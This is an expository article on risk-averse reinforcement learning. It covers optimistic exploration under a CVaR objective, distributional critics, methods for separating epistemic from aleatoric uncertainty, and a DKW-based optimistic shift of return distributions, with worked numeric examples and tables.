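# Optimistic exploration with a risk-averse objective in reinforcement learning

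## Two kinds of uncertainty and two attitudes toward them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Most methods aim for the highest average reward, which is the wrong target for some uses. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin et al., 2019) gives the example of a patient facing a knee replacement, who will have the operation only once or twice in a lifetime and may care more about the range of results from a single operation than about the mean over hundreds. An agent that chooses treatments for such patients should be risk-averse, meaning that it should prefer a distribution of outcomes with a better lower tail, even if the average is lower.

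Risk aversion interferes with learning, because an agent that avoids every action with uncertain results never finds out which of those actions are safe. This problem eases once the agent distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty (called "parametric" in some papers) comes from limited data and shrinks as the agent learns. Aleatoric uncertainty ("intrinsic" in some papers) is the randomness in outcomes that remains even for someone who knows the environment completely. For example, enough rolls will show whether a die is loaded (epistemic), but past rolls don't help predict what a fair die will show next (aleatoric).

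Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that epistemic uncertainty directs an agent to the states it knows poorly, while aleatoric uncertainty can be irrelevant to exploration or even damage it. For a risk-aware policy, however, aleatoric uncertainty can be more informative, since it describes the range of outcomes the agent must plan for. An agent that confuses the two may explore badly or misjudge its risks. Optimistic exploration with a risk-averse objective tries to treat them separately, making the agent optimistic about what it has not yet learned and cautious about what will stay random.

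### Returns as distributions

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward distribution R(s, a), transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. At each step the agent observes the state s, picks an action a according to its policy π, collects a reward and moves to a next state drawn from P. The discounted sum of the rewards is the return:

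$$Z^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_t$$

Rewards and transitions are random, so the return is random too, and its probability distribution is the return distribution. Classical methods such as Q-learning estimate only the mean of this distribution. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, made the case for learning all of it. Their starting point is a recursion in which the two sides have the same distribution:

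$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}R(s,a)+\gamma Z(S',A')$$

The return from a state is the next reward plus the discounted return from the state that follows. For a fixed policy, an algorithm can start from any guess of the return distribution and repeatedly update it using this relation. Each update multiplies the Wasserstein distance between the guess and the true distribution by at most the discount factor γ. This distance compares two distributions quantile by quantile.

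The guarantee no longer holds when the agent improves its policy at the same time. The mean still converges, but the distribution may not. Bellemare and colleagues illustrate this with a final step where the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a coin toss that yields 1 + ε or −1 + ε. The two means differ only by ε, so a tiny error can flip the choice. The return distribution then jumps from a single point to two points far apart. This matters little to an agent that maximises the mean, but a risk-averse agent goes from no risk to an even chance of losing about 1.

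A distributional critic is a learned model that outputs the whole return distribution instead of its mean. Bellemare and colleagues built one, C51, on top of DQN, a neural network that learns to play Atari games by estimating the mean return of each action. C51 uses a grid of 51 possible returns, equally spaced from −10 to 10, and for every state and action the network outputs a probability for each grid point. After a step with reward r, the algorithm computes r + γz for each grid value z in the next state's distribution. The result usually falls between two grid points, so the algorithm splits the probability between them, giving more to the nearer one. Values beyond the grid are moved to its nearest end. The network then trains to match this new distribution. Across 57 Atari games, C51 reached a mean score of 701% of the human baseline, against 228% for DQN. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues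 (2018) later proved convergence for sample-based methods of this categorical type in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which learns a set of return values and fixes their probabilities. The network outputs 200 values, each with probability 1/200, and each estimates one quantile of the return. Training uses quantile regression, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 0.1-quantile, it penalizes an estimate above a sampled return nine times as heavily per unit of error as one below, so the estimate settles where about a tenth of the returns fall beneath it. The method needs neither advance bounds on the return nor C51's projection onto a grid. Its better variant, which smooths the penalty near zero, reached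 a median score of 211% of the human baseline, compared with 178% for C51.

Both critics contain the lower tail that a risk-averse agent needs. With QR-DQN's 200 equally likely values, the average over the worst quarter of returns is the average of the 50 lowest. But neither C51 nor QR-DQN uses the tail to choose actions. Both pick the action with the highest mean, apart from occasional random actions for exploration. The learned distribution describes randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, not the agent's uncertainty about that environment, as Bellemare and colleagues stress.

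### Measuring the lower tail

Write F for the cumulative distribution function of a return X, so that F(x) is the probability that X is at most x. Value at risk at level α is then the α-quantile, the smallest x for which F(x) reaches α. It marks where the worst α share of outcomes ends, but it is blind to how bad things get below that mark. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst α share, and Keramati and colleagues define it through an optimisation:

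$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X)=\sup_{\nu}\left\{\nu-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nu-X)^{+}\big]\right\}$$

Here ν is a trial threshold and (ν − X)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of it, or zero if there is no shortfall. Raising ν increases the first term but also increases the expected shortfall, which the formula multiplies by 1/α and subtracts. The expression reaches its maximum when ν is the α-quantile. If X has a continuous distribution, this maximum equals the average of all returns at or below that quantile. As α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the mean, and a smaller α makes the agent more cautious.

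Conventions for risk measures vary between papers. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) labels the 0.1-quantile as value at risk at 90%. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to costs instead of rewards, so the worst outcomes are in the upper tail.

In multi-step tasks, CVaR can be applied to the whole episode's return (static CVaR) or afresh at every step (iterated CVaR). Under static CVaR, the best action in a state can depend on the reward already collected, because an agent that has collected more may be able to take a risk that another agent should avoid. An exact method can handle this by tracking a residual budget, the target return minus the reward so far, as an extra state variable. Keramati and colleagues instead use policies that do not depend on the past,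 and accept that these can be suboptimal.

### The combined rule

Optimism means valuing an action by the best value still consistent with the data. The argument for it is that optimistic mistakes correct themselves. If the action is as good as estimated, the agent gains by taking it, and if not, the resulting data lower the estimate. A pessimistic mistake isn't corrected, because the agent avoids the action and learns nothing more about it. Many methods implement optimism with an exploration bonus, which raises an action's estimated value when the agent knows little about it. Others use a set of environments that the data have not ruled out.

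Written with such a set, the combined rule is short. Let 𝓜 be the set of MDPs consistent with the data so far. The agent follows the policy

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\;\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big(Z^{\pi}_{M}\big)$$

The agent chooses the policy with the highest CVaR under the most favourable model in 𝓜, the set of models still consistent with the data. A policy and a model together imply a return distribution, which CVaR reduces to one number that reflects the bad luck possible under that model. The inner maximum selects the model for which this number is highest, and the outer maximum selects the policy. New data remove models from 𝓜, so the optimism fades as the agent learns. Once a single model remains, the agent is still risk-averse, because it maximises ordinary CVaR under that model.

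The order of the operations matters because the environment stays the same across episodes, while the noise varies. An agent can reasonably assume that the environment is favorable until the data show otherwise. But if it assumes lucky draws in a known environment, no amount of experience will correct that assumption. The outer operation therefore chooses a model optimistically, and the inner one evaluates the noise within that model pessimistically.

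### A safe and a risky action

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in every episode. The safe action always gives a reward of 5. The risky action gives 0 with probability p and 10 otherwise, and the agent knows only that p lies between 0.05 and 0.25. Let α be 0.25.

The mean of the risky action is 10(1 − p), which runs from 9.5 in the best case to 7.5 in the worst. For CVaR, take the worst quarter of outcomes. It contains all the zeros, with probability p, and tens make up the remaining 0.25 − p. The average over this quarter is 10(0.25 − p)/0.25, which is 8 in the best case and 0 in the worst. (The shortcut for continuous distributions fails here. The 0.25-quantile is 10 for every p below 0.25, so averaging all payoffs at or below it returns the ordinary mean. Value at risk does no better, since it rates the risky action at 10 whether p is 0.05 or 0.2.)

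| Attitude to not knowing p | Objective | Value of the risky action | First choice | If p is 0.2 | If p is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Mean | 9.5 | Risky | Keeps it (mean 8) | Keeps it (mean 9.5) |
| Pessimistic | Mean | 7.5 | Risky | Keeps it (mean 8) | Keeps it (mean 9.5) |
| Optimistic | CVaR | 8 | Risky | Tries it, then leaves it (CVaR 2) | Keeps it (CVaR 8) |
| Pessimistic | CVaR | 0 | Safe | Never tries it | Never tries it |

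Both agents that maximise the mean take the risky action and keep taking it whatever the value of p, because even its lowest possible mean is above 5. If the safe action returned 7.8, the pessimistic one would choose it from the start and never switch. The doubly pessimistic agent never tries the risky action. This does no harm if p is 0.2, but if p is 0.05 the agent forgoes an action whose CVaR is 8 for one that returns 5, and it never collects the data from which it could discover the mistake.

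Only the combined agent ends with the action that suits a risk-averse objective in both cases. It keeps trying the risky action as long as the data are consistent with a p below 0.125, the value at which that action's CVaR is exactly 5. If p is 0.05, the agent has no reason to stop. If p is 0.2, the data eventually rule out all values below 0.125, and the agent switches to the safe action. It then gathers no more data on the risky action, so it never switches back.

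Learning that the risky action is worse adds to the agent's regret, which is the sum over episodes of the gap between the best achievable objective and the objective of the policy used. With p at 0.2, each trial of the risky action adds 5 − 2 = 3. The agent needs about 114 trials for its estimate of p to be two standard errors above 0.125. About 23 of those trials return zero, and the total regret is roughly 340. The doubly pessimistic agent facing p = 0.05 also loses 3 per episode, but indefinitely. Whether 23 zeros are tolerable depends on what a zero represents. Keramati and colleagues intend their method for settings where some outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. Where they are catastrophic, aversion to both kinds of uncertainty can be appropriate. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), for example, a simulated car avoids a hazardous shortcut while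 the crash probability is unknown and still rejects it once the probability is known.

In the same example, an agent that does not keep the order can miss the better action. If it regards every p between 0.05 and 0.25 as equally likely and treats its uncertainty about p as part of the noise, it faces a single distribution with a 0.15 chance of a zero and a CVaR of 4. It therefore chooses the safe action and never learns p, although its beliefs give a three in eight chance that the risky action has the higher CVaR.

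An agent can also misapply its optimism by averaging over only the best quarter of outcomes. Those outcomes are all tens, so the risky action scores 10 for any p in the range, even after the agent has learned that p is 0.2. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls this upper-tail average "optimistic" CVaR and recommends such risk-seeking for problems like scientific discovery, where occasional exceptional results are worth more than steady performance. This is optimism about noise, and it does not fade with data. CVaR can also express pessimism about ignorance. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over the noise first, then applies CVaR over the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities. With the same even beliefs about p, this method would score the risky action at 7.75, close to the worst-case mean. The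 words "optimistic" and "CVaR" therefore reveal little about a method unless the reader knows which uncertainty they apply to.

### What three well-known methods optimise

Of three exploration methods that use a learned return distribution, only that of Keramati and colleagues trains with a risk-averse objective. Their agent combines both attitudes by picking the action with the highest CVaR after an optimistic shift of the return distribution. Decaying left-truncated variance, the method of Mavrin and colleagues, trains on the mean plus a bonus that fades over time. A low quantile chooses the actions in only one test, on a driving simulator after training. Information-directed sampling, which Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018) brought to deep reinforcement learning in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, weighs how much return an action may lose against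 how much the agent would learn from it. Its objective is the expected return, and Nikolov and colleagues evaluate their agent by letting it pick the action with the highest mean. The method is built for heteroscedastic noise, whose size depends on the state and action, as with the safe and the risky action above. It marks noisy actions down because their results carry little information, not because it is risk-averse. The last column of the table applies each method's training objective to the example, once the agent has learned that p is 0.2.

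| Method | What it maximises | Treatment of epistemic uncertainty | Treatment of aleatoric uncertainty | Choice at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic CVaR (Keramati and colleagues) | CVaR of the return | Raises the estimate of little-tried actions | Bad outcomes in the lower tail count against an action | Safe (5 against a CVaR of 2) |
| Decaying left-truncated variance (Mavrin and colleagues) | Mean return | Adds a bonus that decays over time | Decay suppresses its effect on the bonus; a low quantile guides action in one test only | Risky (mean 8 against 5) |
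| Information-directed sampling (Nikolov and colleagues) | Mean return | Favours actions that would reduce it | Noise lowers an action's information value | Risky (mean 8 against 5) |

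## Measuring ignorance separately from randomness

The combined rule needs separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and a single distributional critic cannot supply both. When the critic has been trained on plenty of data for an action, the spread of its return distribution reflects the noise in the environment. When it has little data, the spread is whatever the network happens to output. An agent with one critic therefore can't distinguish an action it has tried many times that has noisy returns from one it has hardly tried.

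The usual remedy is an ensemble of critics that start from different random weights and sometimes train on different samples of the data. Where data are plentiful, the critics should learn the same distribution, so disagreement between them is a sign of ignorance.

### One action, two critics

Suppose an action yields either 0 or 10, and two critics have learned different distributions, each represented by four equally likely quantile values. Critic 1 has (0, 10, 10, 10), which implies a one-quarter chance of a 0, and critic 2 has (0, 0, 10, 10), which implies a one-half chance.

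The two means are 7.5 and 5, and their variance is 1.5625. The variance inside critic 1 is 18.75 and inside critic 2 it is 25, for an average of 21.875. Pooling all eight values gives a variance of 23.4375, exactly the sum of 1.5625 and 21.875. The law of total variance guarantees this:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{k}\big(\mathbb{E}[Z_k]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{k}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z_k)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

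Here k is a critic picked at random, Z_k is a return drawn from that critic's distribution, and Z is a return drawn from the pool. If the critics converge as data accumulate, the first term shrinks to zero and the second approaches the variance of the true return. In the example, ignorance accounts for about 7% of the total.

Clements and colleagues divide the same total differently, by comparing the critics one quantile at a time. Let θ be the weights of a network drawn from the posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible given the data, and let y_i(θ) be that network's estimate of the i-th quantile. Their two quantities are

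$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}=\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i(\theta))\big],\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}}=\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i(\theta)]\big)$$

Only the second quantile differs between the two critics. Its values, 10 and 0, have a variance of 25, which averages to 6.25 over the four quantiles. The averaged distribution is (0, 5, 10, 10), with a variance of 17.1875. Adding the 6.25 again gives a total of 23.4375, but ignorance now accounts for 27% of it, because this split includes disagreement about the shape of the distribution as well as about its mean.

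### Why the obvious noise estimate is too high

Clements and colleagues proved that the variance inside a single critic, the obvious estimate of noise, exceeds their aleatoric variance on average whenever the plausible critics disagree about the shape of the distribution. Both the environment's noise and the critic's own errors spread out its quantiles, so the internal variance includes both. Averaging the critics before computing the variance cancels much of the error. In the example, the excess is 21.875 − 17.1875 = 4.6875. The information-directed agent of Nikolov and colleagues has the same problem because it estimates noise from the variance of one learned distribution. Mavrin and colleagues don't cleanly separate ignorance from randomness and instead let their bonus decay over time.

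If the critics are treated as two equally likely hypotheses about the true return distribution, then 21.875 is exactly the expected noise. This interpretation makes sense for critics trained on enough data to be credible, but little sense for an action without data, where the spread a network predicts is an arbitrary result of its starting weights. The definition of Clements and colleagues works better in that case because it attributes all the variance to ignorance.

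A large ensemble is expensive, so they also derived estimators that need only two networks, A and B:

$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i(\theta_A)-y_i(\theta_B))^2\big],\qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}}=\mathrm{Cov}_i\big(y_i(\theta_A),y_i(\theta_B)\big)$$

The covariance estimates the noise because both networks reproduce the real spread of returns, while their errors, if independent, average out. Each formula gives 12.5 for the two critics.

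| Way of splitting | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of means, average internal variance | 1.5625 | 21.875 | 23.4375 |
| Quantile by quantile, treating the two critics as the whole posterior | 6.25 | 17.1875 | 23.4375 |
| Two-network estimators, treating the critics as a sample from a larger posterior | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

The last row differs from the second because two samples understate the spread of the population they come from, and the estimators correct for this. The estimators are right on average over many pairs of networks, but an estimate from a single pair with four quantiles can be far off. The error shrinks as the number of quantiles grows, provided the outputs of a network are uncorrelated. Clements and colleagues tested this condition on a toy regression problem. The outputs of a network with 10 neurons per layer were strongly correlated and its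 uncertainty estimates were poor, while the estimates with 100 neurons per layer came close to those of a 20-network ensemble. When outputs are correlated, both networks may overestimate every quantile, and the agent then measures too little disagreement between them.

### What the estimators did for an agent

Clements and colleagues built the estimators into an agent called uncertainty-aware DQN (UA-DQN). For each action, the agent takes the mean return from a value network and subtracts λ times the aleatoric standard deviation, which it estimates with two auxiliary networks. It then samples a value from a normal distribution centred on this risk-adjusted value, with variance β times the epistemic variance, and picks the action with the highest sample. This is Thompson sampling, which explores because poorly known actions sometimes get a high sample. It is related to optimism, but a sample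 can also be lower than the risk-adjusted value.

They tested both parts together on a grid of 2 × 5 squares. The agent loses a point per step and gains 10 at the goal. A short route runs along a cliff, where wind has a 5% chance of knocking the agent off a ledge square. This route returns 4.8 on average, and the safe route always returns 4. Over 30 training runs, UA-DQN with λ = 0.5 learned the safe route. A variant that used a critic's internal variance as its noise estimate also learned the safe route, but it took longer and fell more often while learning, probably because its noise estimate makes a safe route look risky until the agent becomes familiar with it.

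The larger test, from the same period (2019–2020), used the five simplified Atari games of the MinAtar benchmark. It set λ = 0, so it tested how the epistemic estimate affects exploration but did not test risk aversion. Each agent trained for 5 million steps with 10 random seeds per game. Clements and colleagues published learning curves but no table of scores. In the curves, UA-DQN significantly outperformed QR-DQN, which was ahead of DQN and Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble method. At the end of training, UA-DQN still chose an action other than the one with the highest mean 10–20% of the time, whereas the other agents took a random action 3% of the time. QR-DQN's scores dropped when it took more random actions, so UA-DQN must have chosen its exploratory actions better. Clements and colleagues tuned β on Breakout, one of the five games.

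### Uncertainty about the objective

Most epistemic estimates describe uncertainty about the mean return, but a risk-averse agent needs to know how uncertain its CVaR is. With an ensemble it can compute the CVaR of each critic first and then measure the spread:

$$u_\alpha(s,a)=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_k\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_k(s,a))\big)}$$

For the two critics above, the CVaR at α = 0.25 is the lowest of the four quantile values, which is 0 for both. Their estimates of the objective are therefore identical, although their means differ by 2.5. A bonus based on the means would make the agent explore to learn whether the chance of a zero is 0.25 or 0.5, which cannot change its decision. (A third critic that put this chance at 0.15 would have a CVaR of 4, so the critics would then differ on the objective.) At α = 0.5, the CVaR is the average of the two lowest values, which is 5 for critic 1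 and 0 for critic 2. The standard deviation of the CVaRs is 2.5, compared with 1.25 for the means, so the mean-based bonus is half the size it should be.

The problem is worse when the critics agree on the mean but disagree on the tail. If critic 2 instead predicts (5, 5, 10, 10), both means are 7.5 and a mean-based bonus is zero, yet at α = 0.25 critic 1 gives a CVaR of 0 and critic 2 gives 5. The bonus therefore gives the agent no incentive to resolve the disagreement about CVaR, the quantity it is trying to maximize.

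The quantile-by-quantile variance would reflect this disagreement, but it also increases with disagreement about good outcomes. If the critics' quantiles were (0, 0, 10, 10) and (0, 0, 10, 50), the variance would be 100, entirely because the critics disagree about the size of a jackpot that has no effect on CVaR at α = 0.5. An agent guided by this variance would keep playing to find out how large the jackpot is.

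### Counts and posteriors

Visit counts measure ignorance without splitting variance into ignorance and randomness. A standard exploration bonus is β/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus uses a square root because the standard error of an average shrinks at that rate. It does not depend on how random the outcomes are, so it becomes small after enough visits even for a very noisy action.

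Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) explain in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that bonuses based on prediction error do not always disappear as the agent learns. These bonuses reward the agent for reaching states that its model predicted badly. If a transition is random, the model never predicts it well, so the bonus never disappears. The exploration literature calls this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that keeps watching a television because it cannot predict the next image.

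Plain counts fail in large state spaces, where the agent seldom sees exactly the same state twice. Pseudo-counts replace them with a number derived from a density model, which assigns a probability to each observation. Let ρ be the probability of an observation before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If these were ordinary frequencies, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of observations. Solving for N gives

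$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

For instance, a rise from 2% to 2.97% implies a pseudo-count of about 2. A familiar observation barely changes the model, so its pseudo-count is high. The estimate's quality depends on which observations the density model treats as similar, which may not match what affects the return. Caron and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Bellemare and others with showing that counts and pseudo-counts can both be read as information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about the model. They themselves proved that information-gain bonuses converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the environment.

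A visit count is the same for every objective, which is a drawback for a risk-averse agent. After 100 visits, the agent has 100 returns from which to estimate a mean. At α = 0.05, only about five of them lie in the tail, so the CVaR is still poorly known even though the count is high.

A Bayesian posterior is more informative. The agent starts with a prior distribution over possible environments and updates it with each observation. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, measure epistemic uncertainty either as the variance of the predicted mean across the posterior or as mutual information:

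$$\mathrm{MI}(s,a)=\mathcal{H}\big(P_b(s'\mid s,a)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{w\sim b}\big[\mathcal{H}\big(P(s'\mid s,a,w)\big)\big]$$

Here 𝓗 is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, b is the posterior, w is one possible set of environment parameters, and P_b is the prediction averaged over b. The first term is the total unpredictability of the next state. The second is the part that would remain if the agent knew w. The same formula works for rewards. In the two-critic example, the chance of a zero is equally likely to be a quarter or a half, so the averaged prediction is 0.375, which has an entropy of 0.954 bits. The entropies under the two hypotheses average 0.906 bits. The difference, 0.049 bits, is the ignorance, about 5% of the total.

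For a broad class of priors, epistemic uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the same rate as the count bonus. Ma and Lee use this uncertainty to shift the agent's reward gradually from exploration to exploitation, and they prove a near-optimal regret bound, though for the average return. An agent could also use a posterior over environments to optimize CVaR, since each sampled environment has a return distribution with its own CVaR. But exact posteriors are practical mainly in small environments, and the agent has to approximate them in large ones.

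### Ignorance about what comes later

An agent may know an action well and still not know where it leads in the long run. The estimates of Clements and colleagues miss part of this long-term uncertainty. Their networks train on a target built from the next reward and the current estimate for the next state, so the estimates mostly measure uncertainty about one step.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, carry local uncertainty backward through time with an equation like the one for returns. For a policy π it reads

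$$U^\pi(s)=\gamma^2\Big(u(s)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim\bar p}\big[U^\pi(s')\big]\Big)$$

U is the variance of the state's value under the posterior, p̄ is the average transition model, and u is the local uncertainty. u equals the total one-step variance of the average next value minus the average noise in the next value. Earlier equations did not remove the noise completely and gave only an upper bound on U. In a small example from the paper, the true variance is 15.7 and the older bound is 21.3, which is 36% too high. The excess disappears only if the environment and the policy are both deterministic or nothing is left to learn. The new equation is exact when no state recurs within an episode and the uncertainties about different transitions are independent. With neural networks, it becomes an approximation.

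In 2025, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, found a way to get long-run uncertainty from a single model. It builds on random network distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the output of another that has fixed random weights. The error is small for familiar inputs and large for unfamiliar ones. Zanger and colleagues treat the output g of the fixed network as if it were a table of values, and compute the rewards that would produce those values:

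$$r_g=g(s,a)-\gamma\,g(s',a')$$

A second network, u, learns values from these artificial rewards. If the data cover everything the policy will do, u ends up equal to g. Otherwise, the squared difference between them measures the uncertainty. For example, in a chain of states, the data might contain only action a, while the policy switches to action b in the third state. The first two states are in the data, so random network distillation would assign them low uncertainty. But u learns its values there from its value for b in the third state, which was never trained, so the error carries back to the first state.

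Noise has little effect on this measure, because the task's own rewards are not used and, once u equals g, the training target is g(s, a) whichever next state occurs. Zanger and colleagues proved that with infinitely wide networks the squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of value functions. On gridworld tasks with a fixed dataset, where an agent scores well only if it rejects the tasks it cannot perform, the method matched large ensembles with much less computation. This is good evidence that the estimate detects missing data, but the estimate concerns the mean value, so it would need a distributional version before it could drive exploration for CVaR.

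### How the separation fails

Using an ensemble to measure ignorance assumes that its critics disagree where they lack data, but neural networks do not guarantee this. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks on a curve with observations in separate clusters. The networks made nearly the same predictions between the clusters, so the estimated uncertainty collapsed there despite the lack of data. A common remedy is to add a fixed random function to each network, but this did not help when the function was an ordinary neural network. That function was almost linear over the whole range, so the observations determined it in the gaps too. With a random function built from cosines, whose variability the designer sets directly, the estimated uncertainty grew with distance from the data.

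The random functions cause another problem in value learning, because the difference between their outputs at successive states enters the training target and acts like noise in the reward. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore train separate networks to learn the reward values, to cancel the random function in visited states, and to pass the remaining uncertainty back through time. They tested this with a fixed policy for a simulated cart that swings up a pole. Compared with ordinary training, their uncertainty estimate better distinguished rarely visited states from familiar ones and correlated more closely with the actual error of the value estimate. This task has deterministic physics, so the test cannot show whether the uncertainty estimate would stay low in a familiar but noisy state.

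Critics can also agree on a wrong answer. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures epistemic uncertainty using both the critics' disagreement and the distance between the ensemble's estimate and its training target. This catches shared bias but adds some contamination, since a single target is itself noisy. The method then compares the epistemic estimate with the aleatoric one, because a new sample provides less information about a mean when outcomes are noisy. The agent uses the result to decide which past experiences to train on again, but does not use it directly to choose actions. The paper tests the method on a simple choice task and a gridworld with added noise, then on 57 Atari games, where it outperformed QR-DQN and ensemble baselines. The two small tasks directly test whether the method separates the two kinds of uncertainty,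 because the experimenter controls the noise, while the Atari scores show only that the estimates are useful.

A changing policy can make the noise estimate too high. Many agents train a policy network alongside the critic, and each policy update changes the critic's targets. The same state and action can then produce different targets at different points in training, even in a deterministic environment. A distributional critic fitted to these targets records the variation as a spread of returns. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) classes this variation as aleatoric and lowers the targets in proportion to the spread to counter the critic's tendency to overestimate. The label is harmless for that purpose but not for a risk-averse explorer, because variation that would fade if the policy settled belongs with the uncertainty that learning removes. The agent would avoid an action as dangerous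 when only its own later behaviour had varied.

Whether epistemic uncertainty can be separated from noise also depends on the kind of model. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared several ways of adding uncertainty estimates to DQN. For bootstrapped ensembles with random prior functions, it found no explicit theoretical or empirical evidence that the uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. Deep kernel learning, which places a Gaussian process on top of a neural network, gives epistemic uncertainty that grows far from the training data but does not separate it from noise. Posterior networks estimate the two separately, because they output one distribution for the noise and another for the uncertainty about that distribution's parameters.

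Even a perfect estimator will treat as random any variation that its inputs cannot explain. Suppose a robot slips on wet floors but has no moisture sensor. Its critics will converge on a fixed chance of slipping, which the robot will treat as noise that exploration cannot reduce. If it is risk-averse, it may give up the route altogether. A moisture sensor would make the slips predictable, so the robot could learn to cross only when the floor is dry.

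## Exploring by shifting the return distribution

Visit counts indicate how little an agent knows about an action, but the agent still needs a way to turn that uncertainty into an optimistic estimate of CVaR. Keramati and colleagues do this by changing the return distribution rather than adding an exploration bonus. Their agent moves some probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one, then computes the CVaR of the result. It moves more probability for actions it has less data on. The aim is to find a policy with a high CVaR from as little experience as possible, not to avoid bad outcomes during learning.

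### From a confidence band to an optimistic distribution

Suppose an agent has tried an action n times and recorded the returns. Let F̂(x) be the share of those returns that are at most x, and F(x) the true probability. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far apart the two can be at any point:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sup_x|\hat F(x)-F(x)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

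Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) presents this as a band extending ε above and below F̂, which contains the whole true curve with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, ε is 1.36/√n, or 0.34 after 16 samples and 0.17 after 64. The inequality holds for a distribution of any shape.

Since F(x) is the chance of getting x or less, the lower edge of the band is the optimistic one. Keramati and colleagues turn it into an operator that acts on any return distribution Z with possible values between V_min and V_max:

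$$F_{O_cZ}(x)=\Big(F_Z(x)-\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\,\mathbf 1\{V_{\min}\le x<V_{\max}\}\Big)^{+}$$

The operator lowers the curve by c/√n, but not below zero, and makes it jump to 1 at V_max. If c/√n is 0.1, this replaces the worst tenth of the returns with V_max. The constant c sets the strength of the optimism.

Liang and Luo (2023) proved in *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* that, among all distributions in the band, the shifted one at the lower edge has the highest value under any monotone risk measure. (The paper uses losses, so its signs are reversed.) A risk measure is monotone if better outcomes never lower the score, and CVaR meets this condition. For a single decision, the shift therefore carries out the combined rule exactly. The band is 𝓜, the set of models still consistent with the data, and the shifted distribution is its most favourable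 member.

### A sliding window of quantiles

Write h for the shift c/√n. Lowering the curve by h means that the u-quantile of the new distribution is the (u + h)-quantile of the old one. CVaR averages the quantiles from 0 to α, so the optimistic CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(O_cZ)=\frac1\alpha\int_{h}^{h+\alpha}F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du\qquad\text{if } h+\alpha\le 1$$

The agent averages over a window of the same width as before, but the window starts at h instead of 0 and moves down as data accumulate. If h + α exceeds 1, the agent treats the part beyond 1 as V_max. Keramati and colleagues do not derive this formula, and the calculations with it here are not theirs.

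In the earlier example, the safe action returns 5, and the risky one returns 0 with probability p and 10 otherwise. Let α = 0.25 and c = 0.4, and suppose the agent's estimate of p stays at 0.2.

| Visits to the risky action | Shift h | Window | Share of zeros in the window | Optimistic CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.45 | 0% | 10 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.35 | 40% | 6 |
| 29 | 0.074 | 0.074 to 0.324 | 50.3% | 4.97 |
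| 64 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 60% | 4 |
| 1,600 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.26 | 76% | 2.4 |

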